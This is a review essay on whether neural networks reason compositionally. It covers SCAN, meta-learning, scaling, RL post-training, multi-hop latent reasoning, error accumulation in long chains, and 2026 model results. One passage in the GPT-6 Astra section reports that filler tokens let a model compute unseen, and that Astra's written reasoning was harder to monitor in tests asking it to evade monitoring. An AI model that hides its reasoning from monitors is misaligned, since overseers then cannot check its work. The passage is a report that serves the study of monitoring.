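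### Writing out the steps

The theoretical limits described above apply to a single pass through the network. Language models can also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next pass.

This removes Faye's problem. On the first pass, the model writes "John's mother is Helen". On the next pass, Faye knows the question is about Helen, so she has to send only Helen's profession. That takes about 10 bits if there are 1,000 possible professions, instead of nearly 10,000 bits for the whole list. Chen and colleagues show that even a small one-layer transformer can chain L lookups if it writes L steps. Peng and colleagues prove that the number of written steps has to grow as the chain gets longer, so the computation grows too.

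*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the number of steps a transformer writes before answering affects what it can compute.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve (the class TC⁰) |
| About log n | Only problems in L |
| About n | At least everything a finite-state machine can do |
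| Any polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time (the class P) |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Such a machine could track five cups through a long series of swaps. Most theorists think a transformer can't do this in a single pass for series of every length. If the transformer writes out one step per swap, it only has to update the order of the cups at each step.

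For the last row of the table, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer writes one token for each move of the machine. It finds the symbol at the machine's current position by adding up the earlier moves to get that position, finding the last time the machine was there, and reading what the machine wrote then.

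These results assume a slightly idealised transformer, in which attention is spread equally over the best matches and numbers become more precise as the text gets longer. Later work has removed some of this idealisation. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, report that transformers with ordinary attention can also imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how many steps they write. They also report that about log n steps don't take a transformer beyond TC⁰, so a very short chain adds little. They list whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question. If the two were equal, written steps might not be necessary for any problem in P, although they could still make the work much easier.

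Written steps weaken another of Fodor and Pylyshyn's arguments. They held that the mind has an unlimited capacity for new thoughts and pointed out that people do better with pencil and paper. They argued that a Turing machine can use more tape without changing its program, but a network can gain memory only by adding units, which makes it a different network. A transformer that writes out its steps gains memory with each new token while its weights stay the same. Its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) is limited, but so is the amount of paper a person has.

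The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that trained models use the steps well. The number of steps can also be impractically large. For an input of 10,000 tokens, n² steps would mean writing 100 million tokens. A mistake in one written step also becomes part of the input to all the later ones.

### If a network only implements symbols

If training does produce something like Smolensky's representations, along with layers that operate on them by rule, Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that the network merely implements a symbol system. According to *Systematicity redux*, connectionism would then have explained systematicity without offering an alternative to the classical theory. *Connectionism and the language of thought* argues that this choice between explaining systematicity and offering an alternative rests on a misunderstanding, which also motivates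 the classical theory.

Who is right about this hardly matters for the dispute about AI. Someone asking whether a network can reason compositionally would say yes if it had learned a symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that networks could implement such a system. Pavlick therefore asks whether networks learn to implement a classical architecture, rather than whether they can.

The choice is also less clear-cut for trained networks than in theory. A network might bind words to roles almost perfectly in short sentences but badly in long ones, or follow a rule for common words but rely on memorised phrases for rare ones. Pavlick allows for this by counting a system as compositional if it can represent such structure somewhere, even if it also memorises idioms and depends on context.

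### Three questions for experiments

The most direct test of systematicity is whether a network can handle new combinations of familiar parts, and researchers have built artificial languages such as SCAN to test this. Pavlick warns that the results are easy to misread. Nobody can inspect all of a large model's training data, so a combination that looks new may have been in it. A network can also handle a new case by interpolating between familiar ones, as two lies between one and three, without composing anything. Failure is ambiguous too, because a system that combines colour and shape by rule will still give the wrong answer if it mistakes a circle for a square.

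*Can networks chain many steps reliably?* The theorems don't rule out long chains if the model writes out its steps. Experiments are needed to find out how quickly errors build up and whether a method learned on short problems still works on much longer ones.

*Do the parts exist inside the network, and does it use them?* To find out, researchers have to look for the parts in the network's activity and change them, because a lookup table could give the same answers as a network that uses parts. In the tensor-product example, they could replace the octopus with the fish as the subject. If the network uses that representation, it should then answer questions as though one fish had eaten another.

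## Do networks handle new combinations of familiar parts?

To test compositional generalisation, researchers train a network on some combinations of parts and test it on others. The score depends heavily on which combinations they hold back. The same kind of network can get nearly everything right when they hold back combinations at random, but almost nothing right when they hold back every combination containing a particular word.

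### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, demonstrated this with SCAN, an artificial language of commands for moving around. It has 13 words and 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. For example:

- "jump left" means LTURN JUMP
- "jump thrice" means JUMP JUMP JUMP
- "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

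Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were the leading method for machine translation before transformers. They tried 180 designs. The table shows the accuracy of the best design in each test.

| Commands held back for the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| All commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
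| All longer commands containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All longer commands containing "jump" | 1.2% |

The random test is easier than it looks, because even when a command such as "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" is new as a whole, the network has seen both halves many times in other commands. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, suspect that this test requires only the weakest form of systematicity, in which familiar words appear in new sentences but only in positions where the network has already seen them.

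In the "jump" test, the network practised "jump" on its own, along with every kind of command for "walk", "run" and "look". It then had to interpret commands such as "jump twice". It did far better in the same test with "turn left" because it had practised the action LTURN in other commands, such as "walk left", whereas in training JUMP was the answer only to "jump". The network's internal states for "run", "look" and "walk" were similar, but its state for "jump" did not resemble its state for any other command.

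Even on "turn left", where the score was good, there were strange gaps. One network interpreted "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but not "jump right and turn left". Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that human speakers never have gaps like this.

Adding longer commands with "jump" to the training set gradually raised accuracy on new "jump" commands, to 38.3% with 8 added, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A network that had learned to apply "twice" to any verb would not have needed so many. Lake and Baroni suggested that this might help explain why neural networks need so much training data. A person who learns a new adjective can use it in any sentence straight away. But when Lake and Baroni trained a translation network on 1,000 copies of "I am daxy", it correctly translated only one of eight new sentences, such as "he is not daxy".

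They conceded that the "jump" test may be unfair, since nothing in the training data shows that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. So they and a colleague built further tests that put only familiar words in new arrangements, such as "jump around right". *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) reports that the results confirmed their conclusions, although *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that the networks showed considerably more systematic generalisation in these tests.

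High scores on SCAN can also be misleading. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation, and Vegner and colleagues cite it as showing that simple modelling tricks can produce good scores without any systematic ability.

### Practising on many small languages

Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a small transformer to combine words in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They gave it 100,000 short exercises, each in a different invented language. In every language, four words name colours and three are functions that repeat or rearrange the colours. In one language, "dax" means a red circle, "lug" means a blue circle, "fep" makes the colour before it appear three times, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after. So "dax fep kiki lug" means blue, red, red, red.

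Each exercise gives the network up to 14 examples and then tests it on new combinations. Memorising that "dax" means red doesn't help, because "dax" will mean something else in the next exercise. The network can do well only by working out the meanings from the examples and combining them. Its weights are fixed after training, so it has to learn each new language from the examples in its input.

Twenty-five people learned one of these languages from the same 14 examples. They answered 80.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.4% for the network. The network also made similar mistakes, such as translating every word as a single colour. These similarities are partly a result of its training, in which the researchers replaced some of the correct answers with typical human mistakes, at about the rate people made them. The best of ten training runs got every question right when the network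 always gave its most likely answer, which is stronger evidence that it can handle new combinations.

The method also worked on SCAN's "jump" test. A transformer trained in the ordinary way failed on 99.27% of the new "jump" commands, but one trained while Lake and Baroni kept exchanging the meanings of words failed on only 0.22%. The second transformer still failed on every command in the test of longer action sequences.

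### Only within the kind of task it practised?

Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the method works when a new exercise resembles the practice exercises, and that meta-learning alone won't enable a standard network to handle exercises that don't. Two groups have argued that even this overstates what the method can do.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, 2025) compared the 200 languages used to check the network with the 100,000 used to train it. For 179 of the 200, the same set of functions had already appeared together in training, possibly with different invented words assigned to them. The network could have memorised these sets and learned only to match words to them. This objection doesn't apply to the language that people learned, because Lake and Baroni had excluded from training every language that matched it under any relabelling of the words and colours.

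In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) retested the network on the same language. They wrote 100 random questions and asked each one with every possible assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 questions, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. On one question, with the examples in a fixed order, it was right 62% of the time when the new colour was green but 16% when it was yellow. That question can be read in two ways, and some of the answers marked wrong fit the other reading, but this doesn't explain why the network did worse with yellow than with green.

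The network also failed on rules slightly different from those it had practised. Every practice rule produced between two and eight circles, and the network could learn a word that meant "repeat three times" but not "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once". Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new networks without any rules that produced four circles. Although these networks had practised with three and five, they could not reliably learn "repeat four times", which a person who understood repetition would find trivial.

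These failures undermine the claim that the network is as systematic as people, but an ordinary transformer with no symbolic parts still went from almost complete failure to almost complete success on the "jump" test. Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that behavioural success alone wouldn't meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for an explanation.

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the same training method to puzzles about coloured shapes on a grid. The examples in a puzzle might show that L-shaped objects move down a cell, green objects flip over, and objects near a grey marker grow. The examples show these changes separately and in pairs, and the network has to predict what happens to an object that meets all three conditions. The researchers kept some combinations of changes out of training. For example, the network might be trained on moving, rotating and flipping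 together, then tested on moving, rotating and growing.

A transformer with 5.7 million parameters did much better on these puzzles than three general-purpose language models, o3-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. This is good evidence that the method isn't limited to invented languages. It is weaker evidence that language models are poor at such puzzles, because the small network was trained on more than 80,000 of them, while the language models had only the examples in the prompt. The language models also all date from early 2025 or before.

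### Scale and coverage

Special training may not be necessary if the training data are varied enough. Redhardt, Akram and Schug studied this in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025), using networks with no built-in division into parts. In their main experiment, each of the 16 modules is a table of weights. A task scales at most three of the tables by chosen amounts, adds them together, and uses the total to turn input numbers into output numbers. Sixteen modules form 560 sets of three, before counting the different scaling amounts. The network receives the input and a description of the task, and the researchers test it on sets of modules that they held back from training.

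A large enough network trained on enough tasks handled the new sets almost perfectly. Redhardt and colleagues measured this with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. R² was at least 0.95 for all six ways of describing the task, including a sentence, a scrambled code and a few worked examples. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks, so the network wasn't simply memorising them all.

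Larger networks generalised better, which is surprising because they can also memorise more. Redhardt and colleagues prove that the number of neurons needed to solve every task in such a family grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Memorising the tasks would take far more neurons, so the general solution becomes the simpler one as the family grows. They have not proved that training will find this solution.

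Their results also depend on how the training tasks cover the possible combinations. Every module has to appear in training, and the modules must not fall into groups that never mix. A small example shows why mixing matters. Suppose each module sends one number to each of two neurons, and the output is

max(0, total at neuron 1) + max(0, total at neuron 2).

For an input x, module A sends x to neuron 1 and −x to neuron 2. Module B might do the same, or it might send −x to neuron 1 and x to neuron 2. Either version of B gives the output |x| on its own, so data about B alone can't distinguish them. But combined with A, the first version gives 2|x| and the second gives 0. If the training data never connects A and B, directly or through other modules, it doesn't determine which output is right.

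The "jump" test does not meet this condition, because "jump" never appears with another word in training. Lake and Baroni later supplied the missing information in another way, by swapping the verbs' meanings so the network could learn that all the verbs combine alike.

Redhardt and colleagues found that rare modules also lowered scores, but that having a few especially common modules did no harm. A developer who collects more data of the same kind may therefore gain little. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, reached a similar conclusion about images. In their experiments, a greater variety of concepts and combinations helped, but a greater number of pictures did not. Two widely used image models, DINO and CLIP, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect.

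An older study of questions and database queries, *-CFQ* (2020), also found that more data helped but didn't solve the problem at any dataset size tested.

Nobody knows all the modules behind ordinary text or photographs, so nobody can check whether a real training set meets the coverage condition. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2024) points out that most tests of compositional learning use synthetic data, which may not capture the variety of real problems.

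### From f and g to f of g

Language models already have many separate skills before the last stage of training. This stage often uses reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model's correct answers to problems and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches models anything new or only makes them more likely to use what they already know.

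In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 25 functions that change strings of letters. One removes vowels and another removes repeated neighbouring letters. The order matters, since removing the vowels from "sas" and then the repeats gives "s", but the reverse order gives "ss". The functions had meaningless names such as "func_16", so the model could not guess from the names what they did.

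The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model, what each function does by itself. They then trained copies of the model in different ways on some of the functions and tested each copy on combinations of the remaining functions.

| Further training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
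| Imitating its own correct solutions for pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Training the model on the functions separately raised its accuracy on single functions to about 90% but hardly helped with combinations. Training it on pairs helped with new pairs and with combinations longer than any in training. Before training on pairs, the model ignored the combination altogether in more than half of its answers to three-function problems. Afterwards it never did, and most of its remaining mistakes were errors in applying a single function.

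The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A model that had the basic Countdown skills solved 17% of three-number puzzles. After training on pairs of string functions, without any reinforcement learning on Countdown, it solved 35%. A model that had trained on the string functions but lacked the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained to insert items into and delete them from lists, trees and other data structures. Training on single operations did not reliably help with sequences of operations, whereas training on sequences did, and usually improved single operations too. The gap between the two kinds of training was widest when the model had to work on several branches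 of a problem and then merge the results. There, a model trained on single operations handled the individual steps almost perfectly, but its accuracy soon fell to nearly zero on larger problems. The same asymmetry appeared in three small models from different developers.

In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning did not teach a model to combine skills from scratch. The model had learned two kinds of algebra problem and then received reinforcement learning on chains of three to five of them. It improved only if its earlier training had included some chains of two. The paper describes this result as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. A possible explanation is that reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reward. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model could sometimes solve already, while a model that has never seen a chain may almost never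 solve a chain of three. *Composition-RL* (2026) also began with pairs, joining existing problems so that the answer to one became part of the next, and found that this helped with chains of three.

A model such as Llama has also read many texts in which people combine operations, so its ability to combine them may not be new. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by training a transformer only on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew exactly what it had seen. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, an abstract describing the same set-up, reports that after reinforcement learning the model solved new problems that the original model rarely solved, even with many more attempts. This supports the view that reinforcement learning builds new strategies out of old skills.

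### Web pages and robots

Tests closer to practical use are less encouraging. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) built web pages from a set of ten familiar components and tested two language models on tasks using those pages. As the number of components rose from three to eight, the success rate fell from 85% to 19% for Qwen3-8B and from 97% to 46% for GPT-4o-mini.

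Some decline is inevitable, because more components give more chances for error. If the errors on each component were independent and equally likely on every page, Qwen3-8B's 85% on three components would imply about 65% on eight, and GPT-4o-mini's 97% would imply about 92%. The actual scores are far lower, so each component must become harder to get right when more of them appear together. The cause could be a failure to combine components or difficulty with crowded pages. A method proposed in the same paper raised the scores on eight components to 61% and 88%, so at least part of the problem can be fixed.

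*Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) cites recent work in which models that control robots from camera images and written instructions also struggled to combine skills they had already learned.

Both language models in the web test are small and well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so we can infer little from their scores about what the strongest models can do. Pavlick's warning about uninspected training data also applies to any test of the strongest models.

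### Coverage, similarity or presentation

One explanation for this mixed record is that a network learns to combine parts if its training data contain enough different combinations to show how the parts fit together. This accounts for the results with 16 modules and for the failure of training on single skills. It doesn't explain why accuracy on "jump" rose so slowly, since even one longer command would have connected "jump" to the other words.

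Similarity to the training examples explains that better. Perhaps a network does well on a new combination only if it has trained on something similar, so each additional "jump" command would let it handle a few more. In the test of longer action sequences, Lake and Baroni's network succeeded almost only on the shortest new ones, which were closest in length to its training examples. The network that could repeat a colour eight times but not nine also fits this explanation.

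The way a task is presented can also matter. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that a model has to recognise that a task is a combination and match each skill to the right step. Before training, Yuan and colleagues' model often ignored the combination. When Goodale and Mascarenhas only shuffled the examples, the network's accuracy with yellow rose from 16% to 41%. But Redhardt and colleagues found that large enough networks handled every way of describing the task, so presentation can't be the whole explanation.

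Coverage and similarity are hard to separate because they usually go together. If a network has practised most sets of three modules, any new set shares two modules with many of the practised sets. Problem length is another confounding factor. Park, Kaur and Arora warn in *How does RL induce skill composition?* that researchers often confuse the ability to combine skills with the ability to handle longer problems.

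An experiment could separate coverage from similarity by testing the network on a task that combines modules 1, 2 and 3, after holding back every task that contains any two of them from training. Each of the three would still appear in training with modules 4 to 16, so the data would still show how all the modules fit together. The new task would be no longer than the old ones. Coverage would be the better explanation if the network solved the new task as well as it solves other new sets, and similarity would be if its accuracy dropped sharply despite plenty of data on each module. The researchers could then present the failed tasks again with each step labelled, without any further training. If the network now solved them, it already had the skills but had failed to identify how to use them.

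## Can networks chain many steps reliably?

Most of the tasks in those experiments need only a few steps. In a long task, one early mistake can spoil every later step, so a model that combines skills well may still fail. A model can chain steps by writing a chain of thought or by latent reasoning, in which it carries out the steps in its internal activations and writes only the answer. Results for one method often don't apply to the other, because writing out the steps removes several of the theoretical limits on a single pass through the network.

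### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Press and colleagues found that language models often fail to combine two facts that they can recall separately. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) recounts that they asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models questions about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge, each of which required two facts. If asked when the author of *Frankenstein* was born, a model must first recall the author, Mary Shelley, and then her birth year, 1797. Researchers call each recall a hop and the intermediate answer, here Shelley, the bridge.

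If x is the book, f(x) is its author and g(f(x)) is the author's birth year. The compositionality gap is the proportion of examples in which a model gets f(x) from x and g(f(x)) from f(x), but fails to get g(f(x)) from x. This definition excludes errors that occur because the model doesn't know one of the facts. A model with a 90% chance of knowing each fact would know both in about 81% of independent pairs, and the other 19% shouldn't count as failures of reasoning. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* found the gap again in newer models, on tasks such as naming the capital of the country that contains a given park.

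According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), several studies looked inside models for the cause and found that a model often retrieves the bridge correctly but doesn't use it in its higher layers. This may be because the layers that store Shelley's birth year come before the ones where her name emerges, so the network can't go back to them in the same pass. Writing "Mary Shelley" solves this because the next pass starts from the first layer. A network that ran its activity through the same layers twice could solve it without writing anything.

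### Controlled tests of two hops

Questions about famous books are poor tests of latent reasoning, because a model may have read *Frankenstein* and 1797 mentioned together. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ruled this out by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to join two invented facts but could join an invented fact to a real one. For example, a model taught that a fictional Kevin's favourite programming language is Python might use what it already knows about Python to answer a question about Kevin's favourite language.

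This result may mean that models can do latent reasoning only with facts that appeared in many contexts during training, or that facts added late in training end up where the network can't easily use them. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, give evidence for the first explanation. They divided people into two groups and included only the first group in pretraining texts that joined facts, such as a friendship and a birth date. The models recalled single facts with 97% accuracy but failed to join them. Adding texts that joined facts helped the models answer new questions about people in the first group, but none of the nine kinds of text that the researchers tried helped with people in the second.

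The models seem to have learned to join facts about particular people rather than to join facts in general. Similarly, in the "jump" test, practice with other verbs did little to help the network with a verb it had seen only on its own.

Larger models may do better. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with networks of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens of public text. Every model scored at least 99.1% when asked directly for a person's birth year. When the question required identifying an intermediate person first, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and most of the other models did little better than guessing. The largest models' advantage mostly disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text. The paper concludes that general pretraining only begins to produce latent two-hop reasoning at this scale, and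 predicts that three-hop reasoning will need even larger training runs.

### GPT-6 Astra without written steps

The strongest models of 2026 can chain well over two hops on some tasks. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reported tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without a chain of thought ("no-CoT"). The model was instructed to give its final answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens. On a task that chains up to ten lookups, Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly. The post classes this task as abstract reasoning, so the score doesn't measure how many rare facts Astra could recall and join.

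Its scores on other tasks varied widely:

| Task, answered without written steps | Correct |
|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 77% |
| Sudoku | 31% |
| Crosswords | 24% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 15% |

The testers compared different kinds of tasks by how long people take to do them. Astra's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, at which it succeeds half the time. Their rough estimate is 15 to 40 minutes, but this depends heavily on an assumption about longer tasks. The available tasks were mostly short, and Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the 37 benchmarks. A curve fitted to the short-answer tasks put the horizon at 2.5 hours. The testers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This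 lowered the estimate to 19 minutes.

The 80% horizon was only one to two minutes, with or without the imaginary benchmarks. So Astra can sometimes do internally what takes a person half an hour, but it is reliable only on much shorter tasks.

The testers also found that Astra's score rose by about 12 percentage points when they added the numbers from 1 to 500 to a competition mathematics problem. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but each gives the model another position at which to compute. A long text is therefore not proof that a model wrote down its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring. It attributes this partly to Astra's ability to solve problems with fewer written steps.

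### *Faith and Fate*

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues moved from two hops to long calculations. They tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles like Einstein's puzzle, and a dynamic programming problem, which a program solves by building up from solutions to smaller problems. They drew each calculation as a graph, with points for the intermediate results and arrows showing which results depend on which.

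To multiply 37 by 46, for example, a student can start with four products of single digits:

7 × 6 = 42, 3 × 6 = 18, 7 × 4 = 28 and 3 × 4 = 12.

The student shifts the products into the right columns and adds 42 + 180 + 280 + 1,200 to get 1,702. Multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25 such products and far more carrying. The graph becomes wider, because there are more results to work out in parallel, and deeper, because the longest chain of dependent results grows. The models' accuracy fell as the calculations grew. Dziri and colleagues attributed many of the correct answers to fragments of the graphs that had appeared in the training data, which the models could match without working through the whole calculation.

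Some digits of an answer are easy to get this way. The last digit of 37 × 46 must be 2, because it depends only on 7 × 6. The first must be 1, because any number in the thirties times any number in the forties lies between 1,200 and 1,911. A model that had learned these two patterns would get half the digits right without multiplying. The middle digits depend on all four products and the carrying. Dziri and colleagues measured how well each part of a problem predicts each part of its answer, and compared these predictions with the answers of GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

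"Faith and Fate" tested several ways to make models chain steps more reliably, including training them on question-answer pairs and training them to write out every step. It also proved, under stated assumptions, that errors accumulate as a calculation becomes wider or deeper.

The explanation by matched fragments is hard to test against a strong model. A person who multiplies 37 by 46 also relies on memorised fragments from the multiplication table. The difference is whether someone can assemble the fragments correctly in a new arrangement, and the falling scores suggested that the models of 2023 could not do so reliably.

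### Small errors in long chains

If each step in a chain is right with probability p, independently of the others, then all n steps are right with probability pⁿ, just as for the components of a system. For 100 steps at 99% each, that is about 37%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns this around and asks how long a chain can be before its success rate drops to s. The answer is

H = ln s / ln p.

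| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Chain length with 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

A small improvement in single-step accuracy can therefore make a great difference to long tasks. Raising accuracy from 98.9% to 99.5% per step doubles the number of steps a network can complete with a 50% success rate, from 64 to 128. A further rise to 99.7% doubles it again, to 256.

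The formula assumes that errors are independent, that accuracy stays constant along the chain, and that the model never corrects itself. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that accuracy isn't constant and that models may correct their mistakes. Independence also matters, as it did for components. With 99% accuracy per step, the success rate over 100 steps could be anywhere from zero to 99%, depending on how concentrated the errors are in the same problems.

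### What correction does to the calculation

Suppose a chain on the right track goes wrong at each step with probability ε, and a chain that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability c. In a very long chain, the probability P of being on track settles where losses and recoveries balance:

εP = c(1 − P), so P = c / (c + ε).

With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 10%, P settles at about 91%, however long the chain is. Without recovery, it falls to zero. The appendix to *Faith and Fate* discusses the case in which c is much smaller than ε, which fits a model that recovers only by luck. If c is 0.1%, the success rate after 100 steps is 39%, compared with 37% without recovery. The pessimistic calculation is therefore about right for a model that never detects its mistakes, but far too low for one that usually does.

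Outside checks can help as much. Suppose a checker rejects 90% of wrong steps and no correct ones, and the model redoes every rejected step with its usual accuracy. About one accepted step in a thousand is then wrong, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Without the checker, a majority vote among three independent attempts at each step would raise success to 97%. But if half of the errors came from misunderstandings repeated in all three attempts, voting would raise success only to about 60%.

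It also matters when answers are checked. If someone can recognise a correct final answer, a model that completes 100 steps correctly 37% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten independent attempts. Checking only the final answer is impractical for a chain of 1,000 steps, because only about one attempt in 23,000 succeeds. If the model divides the chain into ten pieces of 100 steps and can check each piece separately, it needs only about 27 attempts in total, each at a single piece. Mathematicians similarly prove long theorems through a series of lemmas. A checked lemma works like a verified component, because the rest of the proof relies only on what the lemma states.

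### *The Illusion of Thinking* and the replies

*The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) tested models that write long chains of thought. It used puzzles that the researchers could make gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves.

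The models' accuracy collapsed once the puzzles exceeded a certain size. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that the models also wrote much less on puzzles beyond their limits, and that ordinary language models often beat reasoning models on the easiest ones.

A model's success rate can collapse suddenly as puzzles get larger even if the model hasn't stopped reasoning. Suppose it makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, whatever the puzzle's size. It would then solve 77% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 8 disks, which take 255 moves, 36% with 10 disks and 2% with 12.

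*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that some of the puzzles required too much writing. The Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, or more than 160,000 tokens even at five tokens per move. In a preliminary test, models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 were instead asked for a short program that prints the moves, and they did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models had learned the method, but not that they could carry out 32,767 moves themselves, because a computer would do that part.

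The second objection was that the study had asked models to solve some River Crossing puzzles that are impossible. In this puzzle, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat that holds k people, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* points out that this is possible only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Six pairs, for example, cannot cross in a boat that holds three people.

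In reply, *The Illusion of Thinking* restricted its analysis to fewer than six pairs and noted that most models had already failed at three, where the solution has only 11 moves. Neither objection explains this failure, because 11 moves fit easily within any output limit, and a model whose only weakness was occasional slips would have to get more than 6% of its moves wrong to fail half the time. The paper also reports no meaningful improvement on the Tower of Hanoi or another puzzle, Checker Jumping, when models were given an explicit algorithm.

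However, the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, as *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* argues. Choosing the next move is trivial in the Tower of Hanoi, so models may manage a hundred moves there and still fail on a much shorter puzzle that requires planning. *The Illusion of Thinking* found real weaknesses in the models of early 2025, but it couldn't show that neural networks in general have them.

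### The proofs of 2026

By late 2026, models were solving problems that require far longer and less familiar reasoning. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of an advanced mathematics benchmark. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.0%. Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186. The best previous bound was 240.

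On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of proofs by an unreleased model. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counts 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), the conjecture is that a problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even when a poor approximation would be acceptable.

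Each constraint in the problem links two variables, and the value of either one determines the value of the other. For example, x and y might each be a number from 0 to 4, and a constraint might require y to be 2 more than x, wrapping around from 4 to 0. If all the constraints can be satisfied at once, a program can easily find a solution by trying each of the five values for one variable and following the constraints to the rest. If only 99% can be satisfied at once, this method may go wrong at the first constraint that fails. The conjecture implies that, when the variables have enough possible values, it is NP-hard even to distinguish this case from one in which at most 1% can be satisfied. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

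OpenAI also released a version of the proof that the theorem prover Lean has checked. Aaronson quotes messages from the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She wrote that the proof invents "a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction. She also found the paper so badly written that she needed AI to help her read it.

These results refute the claim that neural systems cannot carry out long, novel reasoning. The model had no earlier proof of the conjecture to copy, and Lean would have rejected the formal version if any step were invalid. Human mathematicians also build new proofs from known techniques, so even if the model assembled familiar fragments, that would not be a limitation specific to networks.

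### Written steps, memory and repeated attempts

You can't tell from a finished proof how much of the achievement is due to the network rather than the process around it. Written steps clearly help a lot on some tasks. The table compares Astra's scores without written steps to the best scores that OpenAI reports at any level of effort.

| Benchmark | Without written steps | Best at any effort |
|---|---|---|
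| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 89% | 96.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 92% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder visual puzzles) | 55% | 95.0% |

The two columns come from different testers and may cover different questions, but the 40-point difference on ARC-AGI-2 is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

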